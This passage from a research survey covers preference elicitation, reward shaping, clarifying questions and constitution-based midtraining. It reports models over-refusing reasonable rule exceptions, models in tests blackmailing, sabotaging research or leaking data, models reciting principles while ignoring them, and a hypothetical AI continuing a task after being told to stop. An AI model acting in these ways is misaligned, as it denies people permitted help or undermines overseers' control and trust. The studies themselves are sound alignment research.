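Filtering can only remove what the data teaches, while reward shaping with a large enough λ can teach more refusal than the pairs contain. Reward shaping cut harmful responses by more than four fifths and kept about two thirds of the accuracy gain from DPO. Bhalla and colleagues consider it the most consistent method across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

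However, after reward shaping, three of the four models answered fewer harmless requests than before DPO. On the 70-billion-parameter model, reward shaping reduced harmful responses from 19.7% to 0.3%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 85.6%. With filtering, the figures were 5.0% and 94.0%, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Which method is better depends on how someone weighs a harmful answer against an unnecessary refusal, which can't be determined from the training data.

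The other two methods were harder to use here. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the team left it out of the results. Steering worked poorly on the largest model when the team applied it to preferred responses to amplify refusal. Harmful responses fell only to 17.9%, and the refusal direction itself became less effective for steering, as if training had compensated for the intervention. Applying steering to rejected responses, where the data was training the model not to refuse, lowered harmful responses to 8.8%.

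### Narrow behaviours are harder to remove

The prompt-conditioned view had pointed to four narrower problems. The team measured each on 100 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Behaviour | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the user in physics answers (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Web links that led nowhere | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Benchmarks named from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
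| Tropes of a crude fan-fiction genre (1–7) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

DPO made all four worse, as predicted, but the interventions reversed little of that. Only the reduction in bad links was statistically significant, and it reversed about 15% of the increase DPO had caused. Removing the whole cluster of benchmark prompts actually raised the benchmark figure, to 28%.

The team later found a much larger cluster of similar fan fiction in the example answers from the earlier stage of training. The model had already learned to write these stories, and other preference pairs that rewarded fan fiction in general could strengthen the habit, so vetoing one small cluster does not stop the model from learning the same thing from other data.

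Reward shaping had little effect on sycophancy more broadly. The model scored high on a set of 15 sycophancy tests before DPO, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Reward shaping returned the score to about its pre-DPO level, and stronger shaping lowered accuracy without reducing sycophancy further. Apart from the physics questions, the team found few clearly sycophantic responses in the preference data, so reward shaping had little to correct.

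Where the data did contain a clear signal, reward shaping could strengthen a trait. The team made the model steadily more playful by reversing the sign of the correction, though accuracy fell as playfulness rose. They also encouraged a poetic style, but only on the 6,400 or so pairs that involved creative writing. The model's rating on a creative-writing test rose by 40 Elo points (the scale used to rank chess players), and its accuracy on the reasoning tasks did not fall.

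### What a person can veto

A person can reject only the concepts the tool shows them. On the Dolci pairs, the autoencoder accounts for 83% of the variance in the model's activations, and whatever it misses can't become a hypothesis. The viewer also hides small feature groups and topics with fewer than 25 pairs by default, which reduces false alarms but could hide a rare and serious problem. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. Their method is therefore poorly suited to testing whether raters chose flattery over truth.

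People also depend on another model to tell them what a feature means. GPT-5-mini wrote the descriptions for Bhalla and colleagues, and GPT-4o wrote them for *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which had too many features to interpret by hand. A wrong description, like the "husky" label on a snow detector in Barnes's example, could lead someone to veto the wrong concept. Movva and colleagues had a second model apply each description to new pairs and kept only the descriptions that matched the feature's activity significantly better than chance. Three outside researchers then reviewed 47 features and judged all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. In another check, 60% of raters' own written explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. The team still treats a description as a starting point and advises developers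 to read the underlying examples.

Many human preferences also don't come as separate concepts. Someone may want a model to stop deferring to false claims but stay polite and keep agreeing with users who are right. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a flat list of scores can't express this well, and suggest that future methods represent how concepts contain or depend on one another. They also chose the concepts in their experiments themselves, so it is unclear whether other people could use the viewer to find the same problems, or would agree on which ones to remove.

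## Explanations, decision rules and answers to a model's questions

Someone who inspects a preference dataset has to guess why the raters chose as they did. Developers can instead ask people for their reasons, infer a person's rules from a long series of choices, or have the model generate questions about cases where it is uncertain.

### Rules that people bend

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, wrote ten scenarios in which following a rule exactly may defeat its purpose. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. In another, a company takes back shirts only in their original condition, and a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. Each scenario had six versions, which differed in how far an exception would depart from the rule. The price of the flour, for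 example, ranged from $10.01 to $25. The team asked 303 people in the United States for a yes-or-no decision and a reason, and gave the same scenarios to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Most people bought the flour at $10.01 (92.3%) and accepted the torn shirt (72.7%). Their answers also depended on how far the request broke the rule. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 59.6% approved an order from 0.01 miles beyond the limit, but only 9.4% approved one from 15 miles beyond it. The models refused almost everything. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 versions, and Google's Gemini models, the most flexible, were stricter in 48.

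Telling the models to apply an ethical framework barely changed this. When the team told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to spend the extra cent, saying the friend might be upset. Step-by-step reasoning only reduced the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rates and people's from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. The team trained separate copies of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to each scenario, either as a bare yes or no or with the person's reason added. The table gives the average gap from people's refusal rates, in percentage points:

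| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with reasons | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with reasons, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but their results support this only for GPT-4o. Even for GPT-4o, the comparison is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The result for yes-or-no answers alone covers four scenarios with 303 answers each, while the result for answers with reasons covers five scenarios with 50 answers each. Gemini had all ten scenarios and 303 answers under both conditions, and it matched people better without the reasons.

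The format of the training data may partly explain this. Each answer began with "Yes" or "No" and then gave the reason. A model trained this way decides before it writes a reason, so the reason can improve the decision only by changing the model's weights during training. The answers with reasons averaged 18 words, only one of which was the decision, so most of the training went into predicting the wording of the reason.

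Models trained on one scenario also moved toward people's decisions in the other nine. Their refusal rates matched people's much better when the team compared the same versions of each scenario than when it shuffled them, so the models had not simply become more lenient. Oddly, Gemini did better on unfamiliar scenarios than on familiar ones. If the team averaged refusal rates across the ten Gemini models before comparing them with people's, as it did for the shuffling test, errors in opposite directions would cancel out. The transfer figures come only from models trained with reasons, so they don't show that reasons transfer better than bare answers. Every scenario consists of a rule, a sympathetic case and a yes-or-no question, so this is a mild test of changed circumstances.

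Reasons can also help train reward models. *R-Align* (2026) criticizes the usual way of training reward models that write out their reasoning, which uses only the final choice and ignores the quality of the reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) turned the written rationales in the HelpSteer3 preference dataset into checklists and rewarded the model for matching them as well as for choosing correctly. This raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9%. *GRAM-R²* (2025) instead has a model write rationales for existing labels. This is cheaper, but the rationales only justify known choices and add no information from the people who made those choices.

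### Working out a rule from choices

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring how a person makes decisions from their choices alone. The method does not tune a language model. The data come from people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. Earlier interviews had found that people simplify such choices, for example by considering whether a patient has dependants but not how many.

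The model therefore has two stages. An editing rule first turns each feature of a patient into a score, and a second rule then compares the totals:

```
P(x₁ chosen over x₂) = σ( Σᵢ [ hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − hᵢ(x₂ᵢ) ] )
```

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. If σ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward split into one term per feature. If every editing rule is also linear, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

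The form of an editing rule can change which option a model favours. Suppose each decade of life gained is worth 0.5, and having dependants is worth 1.5, however many there are. Patient A has two dependants and would gain one decade, while patient B has one dependant and would gain two. A scores 2.0 and B scores 2.5, so the model chooses B with probability 0.62. Under a linear rule worth 0.75 per dependant, A would still score 2.0 but B would score 1.75, so the model would favour A.

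Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from assumptions about choice. The order in which someone sees two options should not matter, and how often they pick A over B and B over C should determine how often they pick A over C. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there should also be another option that they pick it over with that probability. These assumptions give every option a single score. With a logistic σ, someone who picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time must pick A over C 84% of the time. Cousins and colleagues further assume that the effect of changing two features follows from the effects of changing each alone, which splits the score into separate terms. They present their assumptions as weaker than the classical ones, but the assumptions still rule out a person who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

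A looser version lets one feature change the editing rules for the others. This might help with a problem Bhalla and colleagues left open, which is that a flat list of concepts can't express a preference for agreeing with users only when they are right. Whether the user is right could determine whether agreement counts for or against an answer. Cousins and colleagues don't apply their model to text, which would first require defining and measuring the features.

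They fitted a separate model to each of 55 people, who had each made about 330 to 380 usable choices on average, and trained it on 70% of that person's choices. The models predicted 90% of the remaining choices in both of the studies that supplied the data, compared with 90% and 89% for logistic regression and 83% and 79% for decision trees. The advantage over logistic regression was larger, 89% to 85%, for five simulated decision-makers programmed with thresholds and similar shortcuts. In tests with training sets of 10 to 100 choices, the models also needed fewer choices than the other methods to reach high accuracy, mainly on the simulated data.

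For real people, then, the benefit is mostly that the result is readable. In one participant's model, a first dependant mattered far more than a second, and extra decades of life mattered only for patients with no dependants. Logistic regression missed both patterns but still predicted 76% of this person's choices, compared with 78% for the two-stage model. Each patient had only four or five features with a handful of possible values, and the team required every editing rule to rise or fall steadily. Free text has far more features, and few users would make hundreds of comparisons.

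### Letting the model pick the case

In the earlier example of correct and long answers, a person had to know which case would separate the two rules. Active learning uses the model to find that case. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles, so it can't tell whether its labels refer to colour or shape. A label for a blue square would show which. The paper's method finds such cases by requesting labels for the examples where the model's most probable answer has the lowest probability.

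Tamkin and colleagues let a pretrained model choose which bird photographs to have labeled, from a set in which 95% of land birds appeared on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. The model requested labels for birds on the less usual background far more often than chance, and needed a fifth as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from choosing or got worse. The researchers suggest that pretraining helps because it gives a network clearly separated features, such as bird type and background.

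This method can only pick from existing examples. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write its own questions. The study's 388 participants spent up to five minutes conveying their preferences about online articles, the ethics of stealing bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered GPT-4's questions, while others wrote a description or labelled ready-made examples. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases. Its yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in all three domains, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People also tended to find these questions less demanding than writing a description.

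### One question, two readings

Someone who asks for an article about tennis may follow the professional tour or want to improve their own serve. Suppose an assistant gives these readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The standard measure of a question's usefulness, which *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) adopts, is the expected information gain:

```
gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given the reading)
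H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
```

H measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer in bits, and the average weights each reading by its probability. The gain is high when the assistant can't predict the answer now but could if it knew what the user meant. With some invented probabilities, two possible questions compare as follows:

| Would you read… | Yes, if they follow the tour | Yes, if they want to improve | Expected gain |
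|---|---|---|---|
| a profile of a Wimbledon champion? | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 bits |
| a guide to the second serve? | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.46 bits |

Almost anyone interested in tennis might read the profile, so the user's answer about it reveals little. If the user answers no to the question about the serve, the probability that they follow the tour rises from 0.70 to 0.95. If they answer yes, the probability that they want to improve rises from 0.30 to 0.79.

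A question with high information gain may still not be worth the user's time. Suppose the right article is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. The assistant can expect 0.70 by guessing and 0.90 by asking about the serve first, so it should ask if the interruption reduces the value by less than 0.20. Now suppose there is also an article about how a champion rebuilt her serve, worth 0.95 to either reader. The question is as informative as before, but it raises the expected value only from 0.950 to 0.953.

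*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this second calculation. A language model proposes several things the user might mean, weights them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to possible questions. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. In a separate question-answering test, the assistant asked less when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. However, the users were simulated, and real people may answer less clearly.

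### Training models to ask

Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can detect an ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognised ambiguous questions when told to analyse them but rarely asked for clarification when told to answer them. More reasoning does not reliably help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally asked less as reasoning effort increased.

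Fine-tuning can directly reward a model for asking useful clarifying questions. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation after each candidate question, scores the question by the accuracy of the final answer, and trains the model on these scores with DPO. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a small network decides whether a frozen language model should ask or answer. Each question reduces the reward by 0.1, which discourages questions such as which jacket a user means when the answer is already clear.

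Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama to imitate a program that keeps explicit probabilities and always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In a puzzle with three hidden logic circuits, the share of attempts in which the model worked out all three rose from zero to 93%. On film recommendations, the average rank of its choice improved from 0.50 to 0.10, where 0 is the film the simulated user would like best.

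Their experiment also compared training on actions alone with training on both actions and the program's written beliefs. For the circuits, training on actions alone gave 92%, because the answers to the questions made up most of the solution. Adding the beliefs helped substantially with films, where the model had to infer a user's taste from a few comparisons. But the skill did not transfer to a type of task left out of training, so the model had probably learned to question people about films or circuits without learning to resolve ambiguity in general.

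### Do people act on the reasons they give?

The program in that experiment used the written beliefs to choose its questions, but people's explanations may not describe what actually led to their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts a 1977 experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position, and they gave reasons based on differences that didn't exist.

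Wu tested whether this also happens when people rate AI responses. Fifty participants compared pairs of responses and then explained some of their choices. Four times per participant, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to Venus, but then praised the rejected response, which said Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

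The swap took place after the choice, so a dataset would still contain the right label, but alongside a reason for the wrong response. Some explanations matched the original choice, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Other participants may not have read the text closely. The experiment shows how easily people can justify a choice they didn't make, but it doesn't measure how often their ordinary explanations are false.

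If many of these explanations are false, training on them could teach a model to give persuasive reasons that have little to do with its decisions. After fine-tuning, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' models gave explanations that were almost identical in average meaning to people's, by a numerical measure, but such a resemblance doesn't show that the reasons drove the decisions. A better test is to change whatever the reason mentions. Someone who buys the flour because "It's only a penny more" should become less willing to buy it as the price rises, and people did. Developers can test a model's reasons in the same way.

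The kidney models can't settle the matter either. Cousins and colleagues programmed their simulated decision-makers with rules that people had reported in interviews. Recovering those rules shows that the method can find them where they exist, but not that people follow them. The team also says that its assumptions describe how people would ideally decide, which may differ from how they actually decide. An ideal can be the better target for training, because a model shouldn't learn to prefer an option for being on the right. But someone then has to decide which departures from the ideal are mistakes, and people's choices alone can't show whether that decision is correct.

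A rule that someone writes in advance can also fail to predict that person's later judgments. One participant in the study by Li, Tamkin and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On the email task, people's written descriptions made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than having no information about them. The only method that significantly improved the predictions was to show people specific addresses and ask whether each was acceptable. A stated rule may therefore be most useful as a guide to which cases to ask about next.

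## Written principles as a prior

A rule written for one kind of decision can fail on a new case. Developers also write broader texts that set out how a model should behave and why, and use them in training. Such a text can act as a prior. If it makes one explanation of the training examples more plausible before the model sees them, it may change what the model learns from them.

### From self-critique to constitutions

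Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant using a short list of principles, without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers in light of a principle, rewrote them, and learned to imitate the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. A reward model learned from these choices and supplied the score for reinforcement learning.

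That method uses the principles to select answers, but the model being trained need not learn the principles themselves. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, teaches the model the text of a safety specification. A model first writes out its reasoning and an answer with the relevant part of the specification in its prompt. Developers then remove the specification from the prompt and train the model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so it has to recall the rules. Reinforcement learning follows, with scores from a judge model that is given the specification.

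Anthropic's earlier constitution for its Claude models focused on explicit principles and guardrails. The January 2026 version relies more on case-by-case judgment, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code that it had not yet used in training. The company intends the code to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026).

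Researchers still use critique and revision. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant section of the constitution. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the results and tested it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The trained model misbehaved about 1% of the time, compared with 19% without the rewriting step.

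### The same refusals after two texts

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to refuse requests for instructions on making poison, and has a thousand example refusals that give no reason. Before training two copies of the model on these examples, the developer trains one on documents explaining that the assistant refuses because it cares about the people who could get hurt. The developer trains the other on documents explaining that the assistant refuses because the company forbids such answers and the assistant does what the company says.

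Both explanations predict every refusal equally well, so each copy keeps whichever explanation its text made more plausible. The two copies would look the same on requests for poison and differ elsewhere:

| New situation | After the text about care | After the text about obedience |
|---|---|---|
| The company lifts its ban on such requests | Still refuses | Complies |
| The company wants a product's side effects kept from customers | Tells customers | Keeps quiet |
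| The company orders it to abandon a task that is helping someone | May look for a way to continue | Stops |

The last row is a reason to doubt that the kinder explanation is always safer. A developer who wants people to be able to stop the model would need a text that covers both motives and what to do when they conflict.

### Charter or profit

This example is invented, but *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the same structure. Midtraining here means training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. The experiment used a fictional shipping office where an AI clerk assigns crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter by checking that a crew is qualified and then favouring crews that have had less work. The other described clerks who always pick the cheapest crew. The team trained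 a control model on ordinary text instead.

The team trained copies of the main model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters), on 190 million tokens of one set of documents or the other, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Every copy then went through the same general instruction training, followed by the same 8,192 example assignments. In each example the charter's choice was also the cheapest, so the answers fitted both rules. The team then tested cases where the two rules gave different answers. After the same examples, the copy trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, while the copy trained on the profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The result held for Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, but the documents had no effect on one with 4 billion.

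The effect was fragile. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite rule cut the first copy's rate of following the charter from 90% to 13%, and the second copy's rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising than it sounds. The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, so only the documents weigh against the 164. If each of the 164 favoured the rival rule by just 1.1 to 1, together they would multiply its odds by about 6 million. A written prior can decide between rules that fit the examples equally well, but a few careless labels may be enough to outweigh it if they all favour the same rule.

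The documents were also a weak substitute for demonstrations. Two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew appeared in the documents but never determined the choice in a fine-tuning example. After fine-tuning on examples that all followed the rest of the charter, GLM-4.5-Air applied these two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For the larger Gemma, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a second setting, an invented version of Python, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models use the others less. GLM-4.5-Air's use of those other rules fell from 75% to 50%.

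### Separating the text from the examples

A text may change behaviour by itself, without changing what the demonstrations teach. To separate the two, Baines and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which documents give a reason for liking cream cheese, either that it is affordable or that it is American, and fine-tuning then teaches the liking. They calculated

```
interaction = T(text, examples) − T(no text, examples)
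              − T(text, no examples) + T(no text, no examples)
```

where T measures how strongly a model shows the wider value, such as a preference for affordable things in general. With invented scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the text adds 0.3 when the examples follow it and 0.2 when they don't, so the interaction is 0.1.

Across six models and two values, six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest effect for American values (0.16) and none for affordability, while the reverse was true for Mistral's Nemo. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the models really differ this much.

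A safety test gave a stronger result. Baines and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on conversations that followed a written specification, then put it in scenarios where it could harm people or leak data for its own ends. The model misbehaved 44% of the time without training on documents about the specification and 6% of the time with it. When 2% of the conversations contradicted the specification, the rates were 65% and 31%. The documents still had some effect despite these conflicting examples, but when 20% of the conversations contradicted the specification, the model trained on the documents misbehaved as often as one with none of this training.

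### Results from the laboratories' own models

Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, followed by a small, general set of chat transcripts. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, but the team doesn't know whether any kind-hearted stories about AI would have done as well. The results are therefore good evidence that training on such texts affects behaviour, but weaker evidence that the stated principles contribute to the effect.

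OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a mostly negative result from three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents in which AIs choose well, one on 230,000 in which they choose badly, and one on neither. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), where several were generated for each test question, each showing an AI in a situation similar to the one in the question. All three versions then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

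On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither, and tests of autonomous work showed no clear difference among the three on average. If stories about bad AIs help about as much as stories about good ones, the benefit may come from the topic rather than the values.

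de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran into a similar puzzle on a much smaller scale. They taught a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training answer opened with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%. But a neutral opening sentence that never mentioned boxes gave 62.5%, and they have no explanation for it. An experiment on written reasons therefore needs a control text as well as a control with no text.

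The contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI probably has more than one cause. OpenAI's documents showed AIs in fictional dilemmas and did not explain a specification, and no later training stage demonstrated the documents' values. The kind of later training also matters. Baines and colleagues found that documents about the charter raised a Gemma model's charter choices by 34 points over the control after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

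*Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from a Google DeepMind team, reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on chat examples improved its behaviour on all four tests. The tests were deliberately unlike the training data. In one, the model acted as therapist to a client with worsening delusions. Training on synthetic documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the improvement from chat examples, but only after weeks of failed attempts that damaged the model's other abilities. Documents can also replace the instructions used in inoculation prompting, though *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the instructions more effective.

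### Reciting without acting

A model could learn to quote its principles and ignore them, as Baines and colleagues found. In conversation, the copy that followed the charter 90% of the time and the copy that followed it 13% of the time gave similarly accurate answers about its rules and were about equally likely to state a preference for rules over profit. Some models trained with reinforcement learning quoted the charter word for word in their reasoning and then picked the cheapest crew. The DeepMind team likewise found that its early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them.

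Kutasov and colleagues found that, across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better also tended to answer open-ended questions in line with it and to blackmail less. Pure memorisation would not easily explain this, although the models' training also differed in the amount of text and the choice of documents. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.

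A model may well need to know the text to act on it in new situations, but the shipping experiment shows that knowing it isn't enough. A few assignments in which following the charter cost money revealed a difference between the two copies that asking them about their values would not have.

### Who writes the principles

The InstructGPT researchers conveyed their preferences to the model through about 40 labellers, who sometimes disagreed with them. A constitution removes that step, so a handful of employees can guide the behaviour of a model that millions of people use.

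A common argument for written principles is that outsiders can read and dispute them, which they can't easily do with a hundred thousand labels. One aim of *Constitutional AI* was to make the principles more transparent, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents its specification as part of building AI that more people can "understand, and help shape". But publishing principles doesn't show that a model follows them. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should also describe how they enforce their specifications and report how closely their models adhere to them.

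The published text is also only a small part of what the model reads. In the shipping experiment, language models expanded a charter of three short articles into 47,633 documents, and another model checked them. Models that generate such documents also introduce patterns of their own. The DeepMind team's documents repeatedly included a story in which someone criticises Gemini and then realises that it was right, which the researchers thought was making the lesson less clear. Finding out what a model had learned from its constitution would therefore require seeing these documents too.

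No one outside the laboratories was asked which principles they would choose for these experiments. The method also does not depend on the principles being good, since the documents about profit steered GLM-4.5-Air as effectively as the documents about the charter did.

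## Training on measured human priors and recorded choices

A constitution states what its writers want from a model. Researchers can also measure what people expect without asking them to put it into words, or record what people choose, and train on the results.

### Measuring a prior one tile at a time

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases*, measured which patterns people expect on a grid of 16 tiles, each red or white. There are 65,536 such boards, too many for anyone to rate, so the team adapted Gibbs sampling. In this statistical technique, a computer normally samples from a complicated probability distribution by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. In the team's version, a person redraws each tile given the colors of the others.

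Each chain starts from a random board. A participant sees 15 of the 16 tiles and has to say what colour the covered one should be if "a very simple rule" generated the board. If the top row shows three red tiles and the covered tile would complete it, most people would probably answer red. The computer fills in the answer, covers a different tile and shows the board to another participant. A round ends when each tile has been covered once. The team ran 100 chains for 15 rounds each, collecting 24,000 answers from 272 people.

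A two-tile board shows why this works. Suppose people expect two red tiles with probability 0.4, two white tiles with probability 0.4, and each mixed board with probability 0.1. If they see one red tile, they expect the other to be red with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. Suppose the chain starts with red on the left and white on the right, and the left tile is covered. People see the white tile and answer white 80% of the time. After the right tile is covered and filled in the same way, the board has two white tiles with probability 0.64 and two red tiles with probability 0.16. After five rounds of refilling both tiles, both probabilities are about 0.40. The chain then produces each board about as often as people expect it, even though nobody stated those expectations.

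The method assumes that people give each answer with a probability equal to how likely they think it is. If everyone always gave the more likely colour, the two-tile chain would reach two white tiles and stay there. The method also combines many people's answers, so the result may not match any one person's prior. And because the question mentions a simple rule, the boards reflect what people find simple, which may differ from what they expect in general.

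### Teaching an agent to see the same patterns

Kumar and colleagues kept the 500 most frequent boards. For comparison, they trained a small network to predict covered tiles on these boards, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then repeated the sampling with the network in place of people. The network's boards had similar simple statistics, such as an average of 7.4 red tiles, compared with 8.4 on the people's boards.

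They then trained agents to play a game on the human boards. An agent starts with one red tile showing and has to uncover the other red tiles while uncovering as few white ones as possible, so it helps to guess the pattern early. People did better on new human boards than on machine-made ones, but the ordinary agent did better on machine-made boards, although it had never trained on any.

To correct this, the team made the agent predict a summary of the whole board as it played:

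```
loss = game loss + c · (predicted summary − actual summary)²
```

The summary is a list of numbers, and the squared error is averaged over the list. In one version, the summary represented the meaning of a description that someone had written to help a reader reproduce the board. In another, it came from DreamCoder, which searches for short programs that draw the board with commands such as "move" and "turn left". DreamCoder can also save repeated pieces of programs as new commands, one of which drew a shape that people called a "U".

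All the agents trained on human boards, but the extra prediction changed which new boards they found easier:

| What the agent also had to predict | Boards on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Machine-made |
| The colour of every tile | No significant difference |
| A computer-written list of red tiles | Machine-made |
| People's descriptions | Human |
| Programs using only the basic commands | No significant difference |
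| Programs that could reuse saved commands | Human |

The agent trained on people's descriptions did better than the ordinary agent on human boards and worse on machine-made ones. A generally more capable agent would have done better on both. Training on literal lists of the same tiles didn't have this effect, which suggests that it came from abstract ideas such as lines and shapes. Kumar and colleagues also found that boards with short human descriptions tended to have short programs, but only if DreamCoder could save commands.

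This clearly shows that people's words can supply an inductive bias that the training examples didn't. But the agents were small networks trained from scratch on a simple game, and the team collected 9 to 12 descriptions of every board. Doing the same for everything a language model might discuss would be far too expensive, so the team suggests having another model write most of the descriptions after learning from people's.

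### Imitating an ideal learner

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), language models recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. "Bayesian teaching" trains a model to imitate a program that makes this inference with Bayes' rule. The program assumes that users always pick the flight that suits them best, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 under preferences that would lead to it and 0 under any others.

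Suppose flights differ only in price and duration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A user may want a low value, want a high value or not care. Leaving out the user who cares about neither, there are eight possible users, each with a prior of 1/8. The user picks flight A from these three:

| Flight | Price | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Only three of the eight would pick A: someone who cares only about a low price, someone who cares only about a long flight, and someone who wants both. Their probabilities rise to 1/3 each and the others fall to zero. The next choice is between D, which is cheap and short (0.3 and 0.2), and E, which costs more and takes longer (0.6 and 0.8). Two of the three remaining users would prefer E. The program recommends E because it scores higher on the average of the three users' preferences. If the user picks D, only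 the person who cares about price alone is left.

E was the best guess given the evidence so far, even though it turned out to be wrong. In training on correct answers, the assistant in this example would recommend D, which nothing in the conversation had yet supported. Qiu and colleagues expected a model to learn more about handling uncertainty from the program's guesses than from the correct answers.

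Their actual task has four features and 624 possible users, and each conversation lasts five rounds with three flights in each. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 6,240 conversations. The table shows how often Gemma 2, the largest of the three, recommended the option the user wanted after five rounds. The last column is the ideal program's accuracy for flights and hotels, and for shopping it is the accuracy of a Gemma model trained directly on that task:

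| Task | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the program's guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
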